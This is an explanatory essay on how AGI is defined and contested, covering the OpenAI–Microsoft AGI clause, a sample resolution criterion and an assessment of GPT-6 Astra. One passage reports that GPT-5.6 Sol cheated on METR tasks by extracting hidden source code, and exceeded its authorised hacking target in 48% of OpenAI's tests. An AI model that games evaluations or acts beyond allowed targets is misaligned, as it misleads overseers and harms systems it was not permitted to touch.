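Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" has a much lower bar. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes it as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" adds exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. In November 2026, he raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%, according to Digg.

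This definition doesn't require a machine to do work worthy of a Nobel Prize, but it can't be used to settle a bet without a list of typical tasks and a measured human success rate on each. Legg has suggested starting with a broad set of tests, then giving a team months to search for an ordinary mental task that the system can't do. The search would catch gaps that the tests missed. Someone would still have to decide whether one odd failure disqualifies the system, because a determined team could probably find something that most people can do and the system can't.

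The date also needs careful wording, because "before 2028" ends on 31 December 2027, but many readers would take "by 2028" to include all of 2028.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on a contract's definition of AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, the two companies agreed that Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology, and that its commercial rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through four stages.

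At first, the only public definition was in OpenAI's charter, which defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

An accountant can measure profit, but profit is poor evidence of intelligence. The iPhone has made large profits without being generally intelligent, and a company could give a generally intelligent system away and earn nothing. The threshold also depended on the systems' ability to generate the profits, so if OpenAI had claimed that ability before earning them, someone would have had to judge a business forecast.

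In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted until 2030. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI would also have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft. These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. The panel took the decision away from both companies, but it still had to apply a definition that they didn't publish.

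The clause no longer appears to be in force. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence lasts through 2032. OpenAI said one reason for the change was greater predictability. The dates and payment cap serve the same commercial purpose as the old clause, and a court can check them.

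OpenAI kept using the term AGI after it lost its legal effect. Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The newsletter Tech Trenches compares the work test in OpenAI's charter, the reported profit threshold and Brockman's personal judgement that "we're there", and finds that they are three different tests. A system could pass any one of them and fail the other two.

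### How definitions fail

A system can meet the wording of a definition without having the ability the definition is meant to test. For example, a machine that assembles one model car on its tenth attempt satisfies the robotics rule in the strong Metaculus question, although it is too unreliable to be trusted with a second car. A definition can also exclude a system that has the ability, such as a model that is excellent at the SAT but has seen too many practice papers.

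A score can't be interpreted without knowing the harness and the human baseline. If a contract required 90% on ARC-AGI-3 but didn't name a harness, GPT-6 Astra would have met the condition with one harness and missed it with another. A contract that required "human-level" work would leave the parties arguing about whether to compare the system with experts or students. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition fixes human performance at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't rise as people do better work with AI's help.

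A judge may also have a financial or reputational stake in the result. The members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel vote on whether AGI exists after publicly predicting when it will, so some of them will be voting on whether their own predictions were right.

People also move the threshold after seeing the result. Hours after Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", Marcus objected that Huang had offered no evidence or definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the threshold. Marcus had helped to develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but now pointed to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

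Marcus didn't invent a new test for Astra, since he had published the ten tasks 20 months before it. But someone who has endorsed two definitions can wait for a system to appear and then apply the harder one, which has much the same effect. Companies can instead pick an easier definition. Musser notes that researchers used to redraw the line between machines and people after each advance, while the leading AI companies now try to erase it.

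### Whom a definition serves

Hanna and Bender think these problems are more than careless drafting, because the vagueness of AGI is useful to the people who promote it. They argue that promises of AGI attract private and public money, help justify limits on regulation, and draw attention away from current problems. They recommend asking anyone who promises or warns of AGI which social or political problems they want to hide.

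The history of the Microsoft clause partly supports them. The reported threshold matched what investors were owed, which is unrelated to how minds work. Brockman's announcement also fits, since a company can benefit from declaring an "AGI era" without committing to a test it might fail.

Opponents can write a definition together, which answers the charge that definitions must be self-serving. Marcus would have objected to tasks that were too easy, and Brundage to tasks that were impossible, so the result favours neither of them much. Both also promised to give their full stake to charity whoever wins. A definition in a contract can reasonably serve the people who sign it, as long as nobody then uses it to claim that a machine matches the human mind. But even a perfect definition wouldn't answer the broader complaint that AGI takes money and attention from more urgent problems.

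### A procedure for writing one

1. Write down what will happen if the answer is yes, then check whether a simpler trigger would do. A date may be enough for a licence. A forecaster who cares about AI research could follow the AI Futures Project, which Lee notes predicts when AI will take over coding at AI companies instead of predicting AGI.
2. Choose the ability that matters for that purpose, and have people with opposing interests agree on the tasks.
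3. Test people on those tasks, and record who they were, when they did it and which tools they had.
4. Describe the system that may enter, including its harness, its tools, its cost and the human help it may receive.
5. Set the pass mark and the number of attempts. Work out how often a system that isn't good enough would pass by luck.
6. Appoint the judges before anyone knows the results, and decide who replaces a judge who leaves.
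7. Try the text on cases with an obvious answer. A bundle of narrow programs should fail. If a person with paralysed hands would fail only because of their hands, the text measures the wrong thing.
8. Fix a deadline, state what happens if nobody runs the test, and then leave the wording alone. If the parties later want a different definition, they should write a new question and settle the old one as it stands.

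### A sample text

> This question resolves Yes if, by 31 December 2028, one AI system on public sale completes at least 80 of 100 unpublished computer tasks, two from each of 50 occupations. The system must use one model and harness throughout, work without human help, and cost no more than a professional's fee. At least five of ten professionals with matching software must have completed each task in 2027. Ten of the tasks must require a tool that nobody has supplied, and their instructions must not mention tools. The system must build at least seven of these ten tools, and those seven must also work on new data. Each company may enter once a year. Three judges with no financial stake, named before testing, decide by majority. If no system meets these conditions by the deadline, the question resolves No.

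"One AI system on public sale" excludes private prototypes that nobody outside the company can examine. Someone worried about secret systems would need a different clause.

Requiring a system to pass 80 of 100 unpublished computer tasks, two from each of 50 occupations, makes it hard to qualify with a narrow skill or memorised answers. Because all the tasks are done on a computer, physical disability and the lack of a body matter less. No individual person could pass, so resolving the question as No would not show that the system lacks general intelligence.

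**"One model and harness throughout, without human help"** stops a company from qualifying by combining 50 specialised programs or having an engineer fix a failed job. The harness can include a code interpreter, because the system needs a way to make software.

The limit "no more than a professional's fee" prevents a company from passing by running thousands of copies of its system on every task at a price no customer would pay.

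**"At least five of ten professionals"** sets the human baseline and removes tasks that are unclear or impossible. It requires 1,000 attempts, which would cost $240,000 at three hours each and $80 an hour. That is small compared with a contract worth billions but too much for a friendly bet.

The tool-making condition is "Ten tasks must require a tool that nobody has supplied." One task might involve 4,000 delivery records in an unfamiliar file format, with too little time to read them one by one. The organisers should confirm that none of the professionals finished it by hand. The system has to notice that a program would help and then write it, which addresses the worry about rigid models that can't create new capabilities.

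**"At least seven that also work on new data"** distinguishes a tool from a single answer. The judges run each program on new records without the model. This requirement is separate from the 80 tasks because otherwise a system could fail all ten tool-making tasks and still pass.

**"Each company may enter once a year"** makes it less likely that a company will pass by luck. A system with a 75% chance of completing each task, independently of the others, has about a 15% chance of completing at least 80 out of 100. The chance of doing so at least once would rise to about 28% with two entries and 55% with five.

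**"Three judges with no financial stake, named before testing"** means neither side can choose a sympathetic judge after seeing the results. An odd number of judges avoids ties.

The clause "Otherwise, it resolves No" also applies if no company enters the test. A forecaster should allow for this, because a capable system whose maker sees no benefit in entering it would lead to the same result as an incapable one.

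## One system judged by every criterion: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he also told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He emphasized Astra's skill at operating a computer, because it can work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages faster than a person.

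Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The rest of Huang's post was about the 100,000 Nvidia chips that had trained Astra and the 400,000 on their way. The Next Web (2026) points out that Huang had sold the chips and was replying to the man who built the data centre, which is a reason to want better evidence than Huang's word, though it doesn't make him wrong. A bigger problem is that Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*), and if he was right then, Astra can't be the model that achieved it.

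Neither man named a definition or a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

### The responses

Astra earned its most striking score on ARC Prize's benchmark. ARC Prize called the model a "step-function change" but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in its benchmark have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

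Gary Marcus had complained that Huang offered no evidence or definition for his claim, but he responded more favorably to the model. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum user, gleem, quotes Marcus's first reaction that Astra looked impressive and that several reports suggested "a genuine advance". Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, which describe a situation explicitly in terms of objects and rules, and he was pleased to see an OpenAI product building them.

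Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra matched all human mental abilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also doubts there will ever be a single test for something general.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definitions of AGI. The definition in its charter makes economic value the standard, which leaves out care, ethical judgement and much else. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. She doesn't believe Astra is an AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But the lack of a stable definition is a reason to withhold judgement, since it counts against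 a confident "no" as much as a confident "yes".

### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the release, the AGI Society, a research body with its own journal and conference, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. It began by noting that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The tests it listed include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, ARC-AGI-3, Atari games, robots in unfamiliar surroundings, automated scientific discovery and driving.

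Astra has results, most of them reported by OpenAI, on many recent benchmarks. But nobody has directly evaluated it on other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence. For two of the oldest tests, the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could offer only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine has to produce something original that its designers can't explain by how they built it. This test may be too easy for a language model, because developers can rarely explain why a model wrote one sentence and not another. A judge would have to decide what sort of explanation must be missing for a model to pass.

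### Why one system's results can't stand in for another's

It is usually fair to assume that a new model can do whatever its predecessor could, and using earlier GPT results for Astra relies on that assumption. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra scored two or three points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

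Behaviour can change much more than ability. When METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which Sol did more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Astra may be quite different. OpenAI gave both models difficult or impossible hacking tasks, without the usual safeguards, to see whether they would go beyond the target they were allowed to attack. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. A judge who used Sol's results in place of Astra's missing ones could therefore be badly wrong about how Astra gets its answers.

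#### The Navier–Stokes proof

According to the AGI Society, an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether these equations always have smooth solutions. Astra then formalised the proof, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, and verified the result. OpenAI disclosed the proof within days of the AGI claims, so many people will have connected the two.

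Astra should get credit for formalising a hard proof, which is impressive work, but not for finding it. If one member of a family speaks Finnish and another plays the violin, the family doesn't necessarily include a violinist who speaks Finnish. To call a system AGI is to make a claim about the breadth of that one system, so combining the best results of several systems can't support it.

Keeping the two models separate matters for the bet between Marcus and Brundage. Two of its ten tasks are making a Nobel-calibre discovery and converting published proofs into checkable form. The discovery belongs to the internal model, and Astra has converted one proof, while the bet requires twenty papers. Someone who pooled the two models might try to credit Astra with both tasks.

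OpenAI reports that Astra helped to show that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. That figure had been 246 for over a decade until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

#### One name, several setups

Results reported for Astra may come from different systems. OpenAI's results table lists each model's best score at any reasoning setting. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, comes from a version without the safeguards in the released version, which refuses much of this work.

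The same table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the footnote about changed memory settings mentions only Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so the date of a figure matters too.

### The verdicts

In the table below, Astra meets a criterion on a loose reading if it clearly has the property on a varied set of tasks, and on a strict reading if it has the property reliably over the whole range the criterion covers. "Open" means the evidence on Astra itself doesn't settle the question.

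| Criterion | Best evidence on Astra | Loose reading | Strict reading | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 72.6% with partial credit on OSWorld 2.0; 41.4% on AutomationBench | Met | Not met | Physical tools; learning an undocumented tool over many jobs |
| Tool making | Wrote its own programs for ARC-AGI-3 games | Met, for software | Open | Tests that don't hint at a tool; tools for other kinds of work |
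| Paid work | 34.2% of Agents' Last Exam tasks fully completed; 65% on Epoch AI's own work | Open | Not met | A GDPval result from OpenAI; a trial lasting months |
| Range of abilities | No score on a full list of abilities | Open | Open | Tests of every ability, with people taking the same ones |
| Speed of learning | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter; 62.7% with the standard harness | Met | Not met | Skills that take weeks to learn; other kinds of task |

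#### Tool use

Astra improves most on AutomationBench, where the agent has to find the right operations among hundreds to complete office tasks. OpenAI lists 41.4% for Astra, 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 18.1% for Sol. Astra's score is enough to meet the tool-use criterion read loosely, but it still fails more than half of the tasks, so it isn't a reliable user of tools.

The OSWorld 2.0 results give some support to Brockman's point about speed. Astra took about 40 minutes per job in simulations, while the median job in the full benchmark takes a skilled person about 96 minutes. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used only the jobs that work without internet access, and Astra left many of them partly undone. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same set, only 2.4 points below Astra. If the loose reading of tool use were enough for AGI, it would be hard to explain why AGI arrived with Astra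 and not with Opus 5.

#### Tool making

The best evidence here comes from an extra experiment that ARC Prize ran with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. Astra made a new set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, search for moves and plan ahead. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for guards that move. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. For more complex games, it built small code libraries.

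Nobody had supplied these tools, and they suited the particular game, so Astra meets the loose reading. When playing from its own notes, it also invented a shorthand to keep track of a puzzle with extending arms. For example, "retract10 to2" meant shortening the arm of colour 10 to length 2. It is debatable whether a notation counts as a tool, but algebra helps people in much the same way.

The strict reading requires a system to notice for itself that a tool would help. A harness built for running code makes this fairly obvious, and a judge would have to read the harness's instructions to see how much they suggested using a tool. The tests designed to measure this ability, such as the vault game Lomekwi, used other models, and some of the larger ones were worse than smaller ones at recognising that a tool would help. Astra might do well on such tests, but its size doesn't guarantee that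 it would.

#### Paid work

OpenAI created GDPval to measure the kind of work in its own definition of AGI, yet it published no GDPval result for Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) points out. OpenAI may have an innocent reason, such as the benchmark being close to saturation. But Astra rated lower than Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, so a judge can't assume it would beat earlier scores.

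Epoch AI has tested models on work its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, 65%. This means they earned about two thirds of the available marks, not that they did two thirds of the jobs acceptably. Meeting only two thirds of the requirements on every assignment would probably be unacceptable from an employee.

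Astra also still guesses too often. When it couldn't answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis found that Sol gave a wrong answer in 92% of such cases. This is a large improvement, but somebody would still have to check Astra's work.

Astra might still qualify under the loose reading, which requires only work as good as a typical employee's on a little over half of some list of desk tasks. Its score of 34.2% on Agents' Last Exam doesn't rule this out, because many employees would also fail those projects.

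#### Range of abilities

Both verdicts remain open because Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Some of Astra's other results suggest it would beat GPT-5's 57%, but they can't be converted into points on the same scale. For example, Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding several passages in an input of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for Sol. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat this ability as a workaround for long-term memory, not a replacement for it.

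An experimental feature in Codex, OpenAI's programming product, also lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier context. If a judge counts those notes as memory, Astra might earn some of the ten points for long-term storage, where GPT-5 earned none.

Astra's abilities look uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, though these percentages can't be compared directly because one set of questions may be harder. Epoch AI's capabilities index puts results from different fields on a common scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads the index overall with 166, and scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. The index compares models with each other, so it can't show where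 Astra falls short of people.

#### Speed of learning

Astra's case is strongest here. With the provider adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize drew the baseline from about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. It had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could win the games, but found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

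Astra is efficient with actions but not with money. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it. The Astra run cost $17,332, which would be about $158 a game even if it had covered all 110 unreleased games.

On the strict reading, Astra's score of 62.7% with the standard harness counts against it. So does the narrowness of the test, because ARC Prize's definition covers "any skill" and a short game on a grid is a small sample of what people learn.

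### Would newer models change the table?

Since September, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. They improve several of the numbers but don't change any verdict.

Paid work is the best-tested criterion. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat GPT-6 Astra by four or five points on the newer version of Agents' Last Exam. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI gave these two and four other models its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra also leads GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, though Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it bad at software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They chose the fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most and left out others, including government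 and real estate. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but a high score can't show competence at the majority of valuable work.

On speed of learning, both models beat GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness, and Fable 5.2 reached about 80%. If a model solved nearly every game this way, one of the two objections under the strict reading would no longer apply, but the other would remain until somebody tested learning over longer periods. For range of abilities, neither model has a published score under Hendrycks and colleagues' method, so that row remains undecided. Better benchmark results also don't show whether either model would think of making a tool unprompted.

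### Which disagreements are about evidence?

One way to find out is to ask whether two people would still disagree if somebody ran every missing test.

Brockman and ARC Prize would probably agree about what Astra can do, since they already accept the same ARC-AGI-3 scores. The consultancy Forrester, which has a low threshold, thinks Astra meets a definition it published 13 months earlier. That puts Astra at the first of four stages of AGI and makes it "barely competent". Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires AGI to match most human experts on most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He leaves out physical work and dealing with people, and judges a newer model, yet he still says only "almost". Forrester and Mollick might also agree about everything these models can and can't do, even though their thresholds differ.

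Researchers could test Walsh's remark about eight-year-olds by giving children and Astra the same ordinary tasks. If Walsh turned out to be right, Brockman could accept Astra's failures and still think it was general enough, and the dispute would then be about the threshold.

Ben Goertzel's view is harder to classify. He told Musser that Astra does only what he could do, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first claim would be high praise if general intelligence is defined as matching a person. The second sounds like an empirical claim, and the result on prime gaps seems to count against it, but Goertzel may mean a more demanding kind of creativity. He would have to say what would satisfy him before anyone could test that claim.

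More tests wouldn't settle Johnson's objection to economic value either, because it concerns which property should count. But they could show whether Astra can hold down a desk job for three months, learn a trade over several weeks, or notice that it needs a tool. OpenAI could start by publishing a GDPval score for Astra.
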